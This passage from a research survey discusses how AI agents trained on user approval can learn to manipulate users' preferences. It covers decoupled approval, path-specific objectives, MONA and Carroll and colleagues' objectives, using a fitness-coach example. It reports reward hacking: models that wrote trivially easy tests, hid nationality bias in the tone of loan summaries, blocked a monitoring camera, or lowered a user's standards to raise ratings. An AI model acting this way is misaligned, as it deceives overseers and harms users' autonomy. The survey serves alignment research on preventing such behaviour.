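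Uesato and colleagues note that REALab doesn't satisfy that assumption exactly, so the low tampering rates there show that the method tolerates some departures from it. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the blocks can't represent feedback that rises permanently only for particular actions, so REALab didn't test the kind of influence most likely when an agent changes what a person wants.

The agents could also complete the apple task without noticing the blocks. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the distance between blocks and apples because agents that rarely came near the blocks never discovered tampering. A fitness coach, however, has to interact with its user to do its job. Much of what it learns about motivating her would also help it influence her ratings, and it will come across ways to do so during ordinary coaching. Kumar and colleagues consider REALab easier than the real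 world for this reason, and propose it as a test that a method should pass before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

### Judging actions that nobody has taken

Decoupled approval shifts much of the work of foreseeing an action's consequences from the agent to the supervisor. One drawback, acknowledged in the essay on Arthur and Hugh, is that an agent maximizing approval may pass over an action whose good consequences its supervisor can't anticipate. In the coaching example, a week of complete rest might be the best preparation for a race, but if the user believes that rest is laziness, she will rate it low and the coach will learn not to suggest it.

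Uesato and colleagues point out that decoupling can make rating harder. In ordinary approval training, the user can see how the coach's plan turned out before she rates it. If she rates a plan that the coach never sent, she has to imagine how her week would have gone. In the experiments, a network that had already learned the task could score any action instantly, so the results provide little evidence about how well people would rate actions that were never taken.

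The designer can make the judgements easier by choosing what counts as an action. A person can hardly say whether a robot should send slightly more current to one motor, but she can say whether it should go to the kitchen. She can also judge a weekly plan or a single sentence. However, a larger action can contain many smaller steps, including steps that influence the user. Uesato and colleagues see this as a reason to add decoupling, since a short horizon helps little when the tampering fits inside a single action.

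The user also has to decide what to assume about the agent's later behaviour. An ambitious training plan may be excellent if the coach follows it with weeks of careful adjustment and harmful if it doesn't. Uesato and colleagues say that approval should ideally reflect what the agent will actually do next, which changes during its training, but the supervisor in their experiments assumed ideal behaviour. To rate plans by the coach's actual behaviour, a user would have to keep revising her standards as it improved, which most people would probably find odd.

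A second essay by Christiano, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, sets out three conditions for evaluating proposals from agents that may know more than their overseer:

- The agent can explain its proposals well enough for someone to distinguish good ones from bad ones.
- With help from other approval-directed agents, the overseer can evaluate a proposal as if she were as smart as they are.
- The agents cannot learn to undermine the evaluation itself.

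The last condition is especially hard to meet when the proposal is text. Decoupling removes the effect of the executed action on the rating, but the user still has to read the query. If she would rate a flattering plan 8 because flattery pleases her, she will also rate it 8 as a proposal. The corruption then depends on the query, which breaks the assumption of a constant offset, and the agent can benefit without carrying out the action. The coach could describe its proposals in neutral terms, for example as "a plan that praises your progress", but then the user would have to trust the description.

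The amount of human feedback required is another constraint. The agents on REALab trained for roughly 100 million steps with a rating at every step. Approval-based training does not always need so many ratings. Uesato and colleagues cite other approval-based methods that learned an Atari bowling game and simple levels in a Minecraft-like world from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. But those methods did not use decoupling, and the noise from large offsets would increase the number of ratings needed.

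### Uses with language models

Some work on language models uses approval, as in *MONA*, but asking for a rating of an independently drawn action does not seem to have become common practice. One reason may be that a chatbot's action is usually the text itself. If a chatbot drew two replies, sent one and asked the user to rate the other, she would read both, and either could change her mind. Decoupling is better suited to agents that act through tools, because a user can read a proposal to cancel her gym membership without losing the membership.

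Training on paid annotators' ratings already partly separates the rated action from the executed action, because the chatbot's conversations with its users have not influenced the annotators. The reply an annotator is rating can still mislead her, and this protection weakens when users provide the ratings.

Decoupling would not have prevented most of the harm in Williams and colleagues' experiments, because it relies on accurate approval and the users approved of the wrong things. The simulated gambler would have approved of encouragement whether or not the chatbot had sent it, and the user whose booking failed would likewise have approved of a message claiming success. Decoupling could help in longer conversations where the chatbot's earlier messages put the user in a more generous mood. If those messages instead made the user fonder of the chatbot's own style of advice, the result would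 depend on how often the chatbot gave such advice and how long the effect lasted. Testing this would require real or simulated users whose standards can shift for some replies and not for others.

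## Can the objective leave out the gains that come through the user?

Under decoupled approval, the coach still tries to earn as much approval as it can. Another approach changes what the agent maximizes, so that points it could earn by changing its user don't count. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt take this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state of the world into two parts. The delicate part, $Z$, contains whatever the agent should not use as a means to its ends, such as the user's preferences. The robust part, $S$, contains everything else, such as her fitness.

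Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call something delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Political beliefs may qualify, because a designer may have no defensible way to rank them. A market price may also qualify, since the law may forbid anyone to steer it even if the designer knows which price she wants. Farquhar et al. therefore remove the reward for influencing preferences in any direction, rather than trying to reward the right preferences.

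### Holding preferences at a reference value

An ordinary agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}[U_a]$. For a path-specific objective, the designer picks a default action $\bar a$, and the agent maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{a,\,Z_{\bar a}}].$$

This is the total that would result if the agent did $a$ but the delicate part of the state developed as it would have after $\bar a$. The agent assumes that its later actions will follow the policy it currently expects to use. The definition of a control incentive uses the same kind of substitution, but here it is part of the objective. The objective counts effects on $S$ in full but holds $Z$ to the same course whatever the agent chooses, so influence on $Z$ can't make one action look better than another.

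Suppose the coach's designer treats the user's standards and her keenness to train as delicate, and honest plans as the default. Over ten weeks, lowering her standards then earns 32 points and honest coaching earns 60, the same totals as under current-reward optimization.

The two approaches differ when her preferences affect what she does. If she skips three weeks in ten, a current-reward coach earns 42 with honest plans and 58 by frightening her in the first week, because she then turns up every time. The path-specific objective scores the frightening plan as if she still skipped three of the remaining nine weeks, which gives

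$$4 + 6 \times 6 = 40.$$

With the path-specific objective, the agent no longer gains from the user's fear. According to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, current-reward optimization and counterfactual rewards can be seen as special cases of this objective, but the safety claims for those two methods assume that the reward function has no direct influence on the rest of the world. The path-specific objective does not make that assumption.

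It also removes the reward for benign influence. A coach that got its user to enjoy running would get no reward for the extra sessions, because the objective is calculated as if she had skipped them.

The designer can set the reference value in three ways:

- She can simulate how the user's preferences would develop under a trusted default policy, such as honest plans.
- She can write a rule for how preferences usually change, for instance that people lose some interest in running each winter.
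- She can hold preferences fixed at their present value, which is reasonable if she expects little change.

Whichever she chooses, the value must not depend on the action the agent is now considering, or the incentive returns.

A small example shows how such an agent responds to changes it didn't seek. The agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. If the objective holds the person's position fixed, it treats the short way as blocked whatever the agent does, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way.

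Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, so that it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then made use of the gap. It averaged 1.43 points, or 0.9 after a penalty of 11 for each push, compared with −1 for the ordinary agent under the same penalty. They think it is often desirable for an agent to respond to accidental changes in this way, but it is less welcome in a coach. If the designer reset the reference value to the user's present standards every week, the coach would send strolls once chance had lowered those standards, as it would under decoupled approval.

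Without further assumptions, no experiment can measure a path-specific objective that covers more than one step. The designer would have to observe how the same woman trains when her fitness has developed under one plan and her keenness under another. A simulator can calculate this, but for real users the designer has to approximate it. A poor estimate of the reference value may lead to poor plans, but it doesn't restore the incentive to shape the user as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the coach's choice.

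### A test on simulated readers

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the objective on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. They treated readers' interests as delicate, but not their loyalty (how often they came back), because a service may fairly win loyalty by being good.

Twenty copies of the service ran for 2,000 steps, and population-based training ranked the recommenders every ten steps. The new objective changed only the ranking, scoring each recommender as if readers' interests had been at the reference value, so a recommender could not rise by making its readers more predictable. The researchers tried three reference values: readers' starting interests, the interests they would have developed under random recommendations, and interests set by a rule that slowly increases each reader's interest in their favourite topic.

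Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, though using random recommendations as the reference worked slightly better than the others. The recommenders stayed about as accurate, loyalty changed as fast as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Swapping the recommenders between copies of the service, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed, also reduced drift at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

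None of the methods stopped the drift. Readers in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see, so even a recommender that chose articles at random changed their interests somewhat. An accurate recommender changes them faster, because it keeps showing readers the same topics.

### Changing a user without an incentive to

The drift that remained is a side effect. A coach that sends running plans to a woman who likes running may leave her bored by every other sport. It would have sent the same plans even if they had no effect on her tastes, so removing the credit for that effect would not change the plans.

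Farquhar, Carey and Everitt therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare this with a program that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases their work, which protects the work well from accidents but poorly from deliberate harm. A path-specific objective suits things with this kind of protection. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people are used to being pulled in many directions. But the articles that most interest a reader may also radicalize him, and then an agent that seeks only to interest him will do damage even though it has no incentive to radicalize him.

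Ignoring an effect on the user can even harm her more than profiting from it. Suppose a punishing plan earns 7 points a week, but after three weeks the user loses all wish to train, and every later week earns 0. Over ten weeks, an ordinary coach compares 21 points with 60 and sends honest plans, protecting her keenness because its score depends on it. The path-specific coach scores the punishing plan as if her keenness were unaffected, so it compares 70 with 60 and sends the plan that makes her lose her wish to train.

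The designer could remove keenness from the delicate part, but then the agent would again gain from frightening the user. She could also penalise preference shift, as Carroll and colleagues did for recommenders. Such a penalty counts side effects as well as deliberate influence, but she would have to decide how much change is too much, which is one of the judgements that the path-specific objective was meant to avoid.

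### Crediting one step at a time

The designer can avoid dividing up the user's mind by shortening the agent's horizon. In *MONA*, Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, the agent maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training never passes a later reward back to an earlier action. The overseer can think as far ahead as she likes, but she must not base her approval on what actually happened afterwards.

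Suppose an experienced trainer reads each of the coach's plans and adds an approval score to the user's Sunday rating. In the worst case, she sees nothing wrong with the discouraging plans and gives every plan a 5. Over ten weeks this adds 50 points to both strategies, so a coach trained on the total still learns to lower the user's standards, which earns 130 points against 110 for honest plans. A coach trained one week at a time gets 9 points for the discouraging plan and 11 for the honest one, so it never learns the scheme, even though nobody has detected it.

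The coach can still gain by flattering its user on the day she rates a plan, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that their method does not solve sycophancy. Unlike decoupled approval, the method scores the action that the agent carries out, so if that action sways the user before she rates it, the influence still affects the score. A large enough action could also contain the whole scheme, so they advise designers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

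### Comparing short and full horizons

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues compared their method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, two of which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024. In those two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether they credited earlier steps for later rewards.

The coding environment comes closest to user shaping, because the model helps set the standard by which its work is judged. It reads a description of a programming problem and writes ten tests. Another model scores the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Then the first model writes a program and earns reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, and programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was higher than under the short-sighted method,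 but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it tried during training. The experiment therefore compares the two methods under conditions that favour cheating, and doesn't show how common cheating would be otherwise.

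In the loan environment, the model summarizes an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision every time, and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model scored nearly perfectly. It had learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that tone to make the decision. Changing only the nationality on an application made its performance fall sharply. The short-sighted model scored about 70%, and changing the nationality made no difference.

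The third environment is a grid world where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data released with the original paper. After ordinary training, a neural network blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes. With one-step training and perfect approval, it never blocked the camera and completed the task as intended in 99.9% of episodes.

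Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid world and added errors to the approval. Longer horizons made the agent more likely to block the camera, but they also helped it do the task when the approval was inaccurate. Even with large errors, at least one horizon gave good performance without the agent blocking the camera. A designer might struggle to find that horizon, because the method is meant for cases where she can't recognize cheating. A longer horizon can also lower the reward. In one small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

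### Where the approval comes from

The results depend on calculating approval without using outcomes. In a further loan experiment, the researchers calculated approval by giving each summary to a frozen copy of the model and checking how well the copy's decision turned out. The model being trained could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality affected the decisions again. A coach would have the same opportunity to gain approval by influencing users if its approval came from their average ratings over the following nine weeks.

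An overseer can also restore this incentive if she bases her approval only on accurate predictions of the wrong outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues give the example of a prediction market that sets the approval for loan summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality and bet on a high score without saying why. In the coaching example, a perfect forecaster of ratings would know that a discouraging first plan earns 4 points and makes 76 more possible, while an honest one earns 6 and makes 71 more possible. If the overseer reported these forecasts as her approval, the coach would still lower the user's standards, with her approval at each step. She has to approve of what she thinks is good for the user, which may differ from what the user will rate highly.

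Real overseers are neither perfect nor always available, so Heath tested approval from a trained predictor in the grid world. The approval score was the estimated probability of intended behaviour minus the estimated probability of cheating. In the best run with this approval, the agent never cheated, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. This is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. The run used 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had a single run. Heath leaves open whether, with longer training, the agent would learn the task or learn to block the camera.

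### How much foresight can approval replace?

In these experiments, the short-sighted agents lost only reward that they should not have had. The extra 30 percentage points on loans came from using nationality. But short-sighted agents can also miss good plans when the overseer can't see why they are good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. An agent that needed their approval for each move would probably not have learned it.

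Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks this sacrifices too much. He imagines a fitness agent whose reward covers only the next hour. It would have less reason to scheme against its user but would lose the ability to make good long-term plans, which is much of what Silver and Sutton want from agents that learn by experience. They welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while their colleagues at DeepMind designed *MONA* to avoid them. Byrnes considers the benefit and the danger inseparable. He finds *MONA* too limiting and thinks, with regret, that artificial general intelligence will probably need long-term goals.

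In a post about *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah answer this kind of objection by distinguishing two sources of foresight. An agent can learn through optimization which early actions led to high rewards later, or the overseer can reward an action based on what it is likely to lead to. Their approach keeps only the second source. The agent loses only the good plans that nobody can be brought to understand. It can still work faster than people and on a larger scale, and it can propose a new strategy if it can explain why the strategy should work.

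Two theorems in *MONA* support part of this answer. If the approval equals the reward that an expert would go on to collect after the agent's action, the agent chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over next. For example, if a week of slow runs earns 5 now and 50 later under the trainer's own plans, and a week of sprints earns 7 now and 45 later, the agent picks the slow runs because they total 55 rather than 52. An agent that chooses this way at every step collects at least as much reward as the expert from any starting state. If the expert's policy is optimal, the agent's policy is optimal too.

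The theorems show that a one-step agent can pursue long-term plans, but they assume an overseer who scores every action correctly. An overseer who could do that for the best possible policy would already know most of the solution. Byrnes is concerned with tasks where nobody knows the solution, and the theorems don't show how an agent could discover it.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. The researchers chose tasks where the strategy with the highest measured reward was a form of cheating, and the episodes with language models had only two steps. No task had a truly better strategy that the overseer could not foresee. In the discussion below the *MONA* post, a member of the team was asked about ordinary tasks and replied that they had tried more realistic settings but found it hard to get even standard multi-step training to work with language models. The 2025 paper did not recommend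 the method for the systems then in use, because developers could still notice and correct most cheating.

How much an agent loses probably depends on how well people already understand its task. A fitness coach would lose little, since a good trainer can explain why slow runs in March help in a June race. It would lose more if an unfamiliar routine worked better for reasons no trainer had thought of. The trainer could learn to approve of that routine by studying the records of past users, but her approval would then depend on outcomes again. She may find a better way to train if she judges past plans by race times, but if she judges them by users' ratings, she may find that discouraging plans come before very high ratings and start to approve of them.

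## Which changes in a user should an agent be allowed to cause?

A trainer who approves the coach's plans has to decide which changes in the user are good for her. The other fixes need such a decision too, although in some of them it is built in as a default. Current-reward optimization judges outcomes by the user's current preferences, and a path-specific objective gives no credit for influencing her preferences, whether the influence is good or bad.

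Carroll and colleagues looked for a general rule by comparing eight objectives that an assistant could pursue when a person's preferences change. Each either rewarded influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that the assistant would often do nothing.

### Two Bobs and one recommender

Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, resembles Everitt and colleagues' model of a modifiable reward. It has states, actions, a set $\Theta$ of "cognitive states", a transition rule

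$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t),$$

and a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each $\theta$ in $\Theta$. A cognitive state covers everything in a person that affects how she evaluates the agent's actions, including her tastes, beliefs and moods, and the agent's actions can change it. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' model, this one has no intended $\Theta_*$ behind the changing reward functions, so it leaves open whose evaluation is right.

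A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Evaluating a policy with respect to a cognitive state $\theta$ means applying that $\theta$ to every step, including steps at which the person is in a different state. If one policy is optimal with respect to every $\theta$ that the person could reach, the agent can follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

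Bob's case, in which a recommender can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, is ambiguous. Exposure to conspiracy theories puts him in the influenced state, and he returns to his natural state when the recommender leaves him alone. He values each step as follows:

| | Recommender leaves him alone | Recommender shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

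Over ten steps, natural Bob gives 100 points to a recommender that always leaves him alone and −1,000 to one that always shows him conspiracy theories. The conspiracy theorist gives the first −1,000 and the second 1,000. They rank the two recommenders in opposite orders, so the designer has to choose whose values count at each step.

Adding up whatever Bob feels at the time gives 800 points for constant exposure and 100 for leaving him alone. This assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, so it may be less impartial than it looks. If natural Bob minded the first exposure enough, he could prevent it with a low enough rating, which over ten steps would have to be below −800. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings in response, and neither would have a reason to stop.

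The moment-by-moment total can even go against a preference that all of a person's selves share. In another of their examples, an action puts someone in a state where she rates everything 20 points higher. Doing nothing is worth 5 to her in her original state and 25 in the new one, while the action is worth 0 and 20. In both states she would rather the agent did nothing. Yet over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, and acting nine times before stopping earns

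$$0 + 8 \times 20 + 25 = 185.$$

### Eight objectives

The objectives differ in whose evaluation they use. Their results for Bob, and for Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate it, are as follows:

| Objective | Who evaluates each step | Bob, starting in his natural state | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Turned into a conspiracy theorist | Left alone |
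| Final reward | The person at the end | Turned into a conspiracy theorist | Encouraged until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Left alone | Encouraged |
| Natural shifts | The person as he would have been by then without the system | Left alone | Encouraged |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, if his preferences develop as they would have without the system | Left alone | Left alone |
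| Myopic reward | The person at that moment, with no credit for later steps | Left alone | Encouraged |
| Privileged reward | One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every self he could become | Left alone | Left alone |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to influence people. It is based on the idea that people judge best in hindsight, but the agent can influence what they will value when they look back. Even in a single step, the recommender gains by converting Bob, because he then rates the exposure 100, whereas he would have rated being left alone 10.

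Using the initial reward removes that gain but can hold people to what they used to want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this criticism to societies, arguing that systems that strongly align users to their historical preferences become increasingly mismatched with a changing environment. Following natural shifts partly fixes this. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest after one step if left alone, a recommender that follows natural shifts shows him the theories once and then stops. This is essentially a counterfactual reward with inaction as the safe policy, so it doesn't help people improve in ways they wouldn't have managed by themselves.

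The constrained objective is stricter because it forbids any policy that would change how the person's preferences develop, even as a side effect. For example, a coach under this constraint could not teach its user to like running.

Privileged reward allows beneficial influence if the designer knows which of the user's selves to trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but nobody can put a person in that state and ask. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) considers the more modest idea of satisfying the preferences people would have if they were better informed. This helps when a user is mistaken about the facts, but it doesn't settle what an assistant should do when her informed preferences change.

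ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, has two conditions. Every reachable self must find the policy at least as good as inaction:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta\Big] \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the agent must not choose one if another is better for some self and worse for none. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying undecided is worst. The assistant may encourage either career. This rule doesn't require comparing one self's points with another's, so it avoids the problem of the two Bobs' scales.

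### What current training resembles

Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already choose among these objectives without meaning to. Training a recommender with reinforcement learning comes closest to optimizing real-time reward. Training a reward model once and then using it to optimize long conversations comes closest to optimizing initial reward.

Whether training a chatbot on annotators' comparisons resembles final reward or myopic reward depends on what counts as a step. It resembles final reward if each word is a step, because the annotator judges the reply after reading it and the reply may have swayed her. It resembles myopic reward if each reply is a step. With ratings from users, a thumbs up after every message would approximate real-time reward, and one rating for a whole conversation would approximate final reward.

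Carroll and colleagues also show how retraining can lengthen a recommender's horizon. If a platform picks each video for its predicted effect on session length and keeps retraining its predictions on the results, each round of retraining amounts to a step of policy improvement. If the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender approaches the best long-term strategy.

These comparisons depend on strong assumptions. The agent must be able to tell a person's cognitive state from what it observes, people in the same state must change in the same way, and the training must cover all the states that matter. Otherwise the learned reward blends the judgements of many people in different states. Carroll and colleagues liken this blend to a privileged reward that nobody deliberately chose. Commercial chatbots are probably trained on such a blend. Carroll and colleagues analyse what the training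 rewards and do not measure how any deployed system changed its users.

### Teaching her to enjoy exercise

In Carroll and colleagues' coaching example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge energizes her, and she then rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100. Once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired, though she knows she won't want it at those times.

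These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective calculated from them alone must treat the two cases alike. It either lets the recommender turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or stops the trainer from getting Diana off the sofa. Many people would want the trainer to help Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. If they are right, no such objective gets both cases right.

Carroll and colleagues are less sure about Diana. They consider leaving her alone more or less acceptable, but they find nudging her hard to assess because she may be right not to want anyone to bother her. An agent that never intervenes can also do harm. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

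A kitchen game shows how an agent might prevent a legitimate change. The player can carry onions to the pot or plates to the counter, and doing either task makes her enjoy it more. Each dish needs three onions and one plate. At first she enjoys only carrying plates. A robot that maximizes real-time reward would block the plates until she took up carrying onions, because she would get more enjoyment from each dish if she liked that task. A robot that maximizes her initial reward would stop her from carrying even one onion, since she might come to enjoy it. Either robot would keep her from finding out what she likes.

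Bob and Diana may look alike only because the numbers leave out what matters. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly relies on this, but doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant as rewards. The missing information probably includes how the change comes about. A woman might end up with the same preferences whether a coach teaches her to enjoy running, by choosing routes she likes and letting her notice that she sleeps better, or makes her feel worthless on the days she rests.

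### Teaching her to accept less

The coach that lowers its user's standards produces what philosophers call an adaptive preference. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines these as preferences people form in response to their circumstances and opportunities, typically by scaling back their desires to what is probable or at least possible. The standard example is the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

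According to Breakey, few commentators wholly dismiss such preferences, but critics object to them on two grounds. Jon Elster argued that they are not autonomous. Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, who focus on people's capabilities (what they are actually able to do and be), worry that people who have long gone without may become content with very little, so their contentment is poor evidence that they are doing well. A coach that relies on ratings is using this kind of evidence.

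*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. It separates good ones from bad ones by the person's own appraisal of the preference. This gives a sensible answer for a runner who ruins her knee, comes to love swimming and is glad of the change. It is harder to apply to the woman with the coach, because the remarks that lowered her standards may also have changed how she appraises them. If she is now content with strolls and thinks it wise to be content, her appraisal will not reveal a problem.

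Elster's concern about autonomy better fits the woman who could have kept up her training. She adapted to a limit that the coach suggested because doing so would raise its ratings, whereas the injured runner adapted to a real limit. To tell these cases apart, a designer needs a record of what the coach told her and what she could have achieved, as well as her present opinion.

ParetoUD gives a mixed answer here. As before, lowering her standards raises an easy plan from 3 to 9, and an honest plan stays at 6 and a discouraging one at 4. Suppose that a week without any plan is worth 2 by either standard. Over ten weeks the coach's options come to:

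| | Present standards | Lowered standards |
|---|---|---|
| No coach | 20 | 20 |
| Ten honest plans | 60 | 60 |
| Two discouraging plans, then eight easy ones | 32 | 80 |
| Three honest plans and seven easy ones | 39 | 81 |
| Ten easy plans | 30 | 90 |

The discouraging scheme fails because the mixture in the next row is better by both standards. But ten easy plans pass, because they beat having no coach by both standards and no other option is better by one standard without being worse by the other. The coach is therefore allowed to send strolls to a woman who wants to get fit, for the sake of a self she might never become. If the designer used honest plans as the baseline instead of no coach, only honest plans would pass. The choice of baseline can make ParetoUD too permissive as well as too cautious.

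### A user who asks to be changed

Carroll and colleagues open with the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget what she said and order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but they conflict. An assistant trained to maximize her later satisfaction might never face this conflict, because it could soothe her worries about her health until she was happy with fast food.

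Alice has a preference about her own future preferences, which the model can't represent directly because its reward functions evaluate states and actions. They can favour a change in $\theta$ only through the value of those states and actions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting reward functions also evaluate transitions between reward functions. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call for research on preferences about preferences and distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

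People also care about what causes a change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) describes self-development as a change that a person starts voluntarily by gathering knowledge or experience, and manipulation as a change that someone else deliberately causes without her permission and that reduces her autonomy. By this definition, manipulation need not be secret. A coach could tell its user exactly how its discouraging remarks work and still manipulate her with them.

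The user's permission seems a promising test. A woman who asks a coaching agent to help her enjoy running has permitted it to make that change, but not to lower her standards. But when she changes her mind, the designer has to decide whether her earlier or later self can give or withdraw permission.

If the earlier self decides, Derek's assistant must keep him at his poetry even if he hates it. Letting the later self decide would allow the coach to lower a user's standards and then get her permission. A safer rule requires permission beforehand and lets the user stop at any time. Derek could then give up poetry, and Bob's being happy with the result wouldn't justify what his recommender did. But Alice could also cancel her original request whenever she was hungry, which would make it almost useless. She might prefer a delay, so that a cancellation takes effect only the next morning.

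The coach may still influence the permission itself:

$$\text{plan} \to \text{request} \to \text{permitted change} \to \text{rating}.$$

If a coaching agent gives a user impossible plans for a month, she may ask for help with being less ambitious. Her request would be sincere, but the agent would have caused it. Her permission for the agent to change her is therefore most trustworthy when she gives it before the agent has had a chance to affect her, or to someone who gains nothing from her answer.

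### Limits instead of a best outcome

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply to Carroll and colleagues that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. They overstate the problem when they argue that ParetoUD reduces to inaction, on the grounds that inaction always satisfies it. Inaction always meets the first condition, but in Taylor's case it fails the second, because encouraging either career is better for every self. Carroll and colleagues do concede that in many settings inaction may be the only option left.

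Kanwal and Tran propose to let the agent pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

- Her immediate wants, goals, commitments and values should not come into lasting conflict (inner coherence).
- At the end of the period, she should not look back and wish that it had gone differently (reflective endorsement).
- Her preferences should not move too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them (bounded influence).
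- The factual beliefs behind her preferences should not become less accurate (epistemic integrity).
- When the agent is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open (empowerment).

They have not tested these limits in a working system, but we can apply them to the coach. Two of the limits would not stop it from lowering the woman's standards. If she is content with strolls, she may well endorse the past ten weeks, so reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward. She may also have less inner conflict than when she had to drag herself out to run, which would count in the coach's favour under coherence.

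For bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between her expected preferences under the agent's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline $\pi_0$,

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

and limit both its size at each step and its sum over time. If the coach raises the user's mark for a stroll from 3 to 9 for eight weeks, the sum is 48. If it teaches her to enjoy running and her mark for a run rises from 3 to 9 for eight weeks, the sum is also 48. A budget of 40 forbids both and a budget of 50 allows both. Distance alone can limit the damage but can't distinguish a good change from a bad one.

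The formula has two further gaps. It uses averages, so a news service equally likely to push a reader to either political extreme could score zero. Kanwal and Tran intend the limit at each step to slow change, but it restricts how far the reader is from the baseline, so it allows a sudden jump that stays just inside the limit.

A well-chosen baseline can make the measure more useful. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for education might be what a human tutor would do. If the coach's baseline is what a good human trainer would do, then learning to enjoy running counts as little or no influence, while giving up on fitness counts fully as influence. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences involve addiction or violence, because leaving that person alone may do more harm.

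Epistemic integrity would rule out the coach's behavior if its remarks made the user underestimate what she could achieve, even if each remark was true. Empowerment might rule it out too, because an unfit woman has fewer options, although Kanwal and Tran do not give a formula for this limit. They describe the five limits as one possible set and leave the measures and thresholds for later research. The limits are most useful in combination. The ones that best protect the coach's user depend on what a good trainer would have done and how fit she could become, which the coach can't change by pleasing her.

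A designer can also allow a change while rewarding only some ways of producing it. Suppose the woman initially asks for help learning to enjoy running. If a trainer scores each plan by how well it serves that request, and gives lower scores to plans that work through fear or false beliefs, the coach has an incentive to help her change by means she would accept. The trainer can still consider her later ratings, as long as they don't decide the score.

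## Does a reward that users can correct make agents that learn from experience safer?

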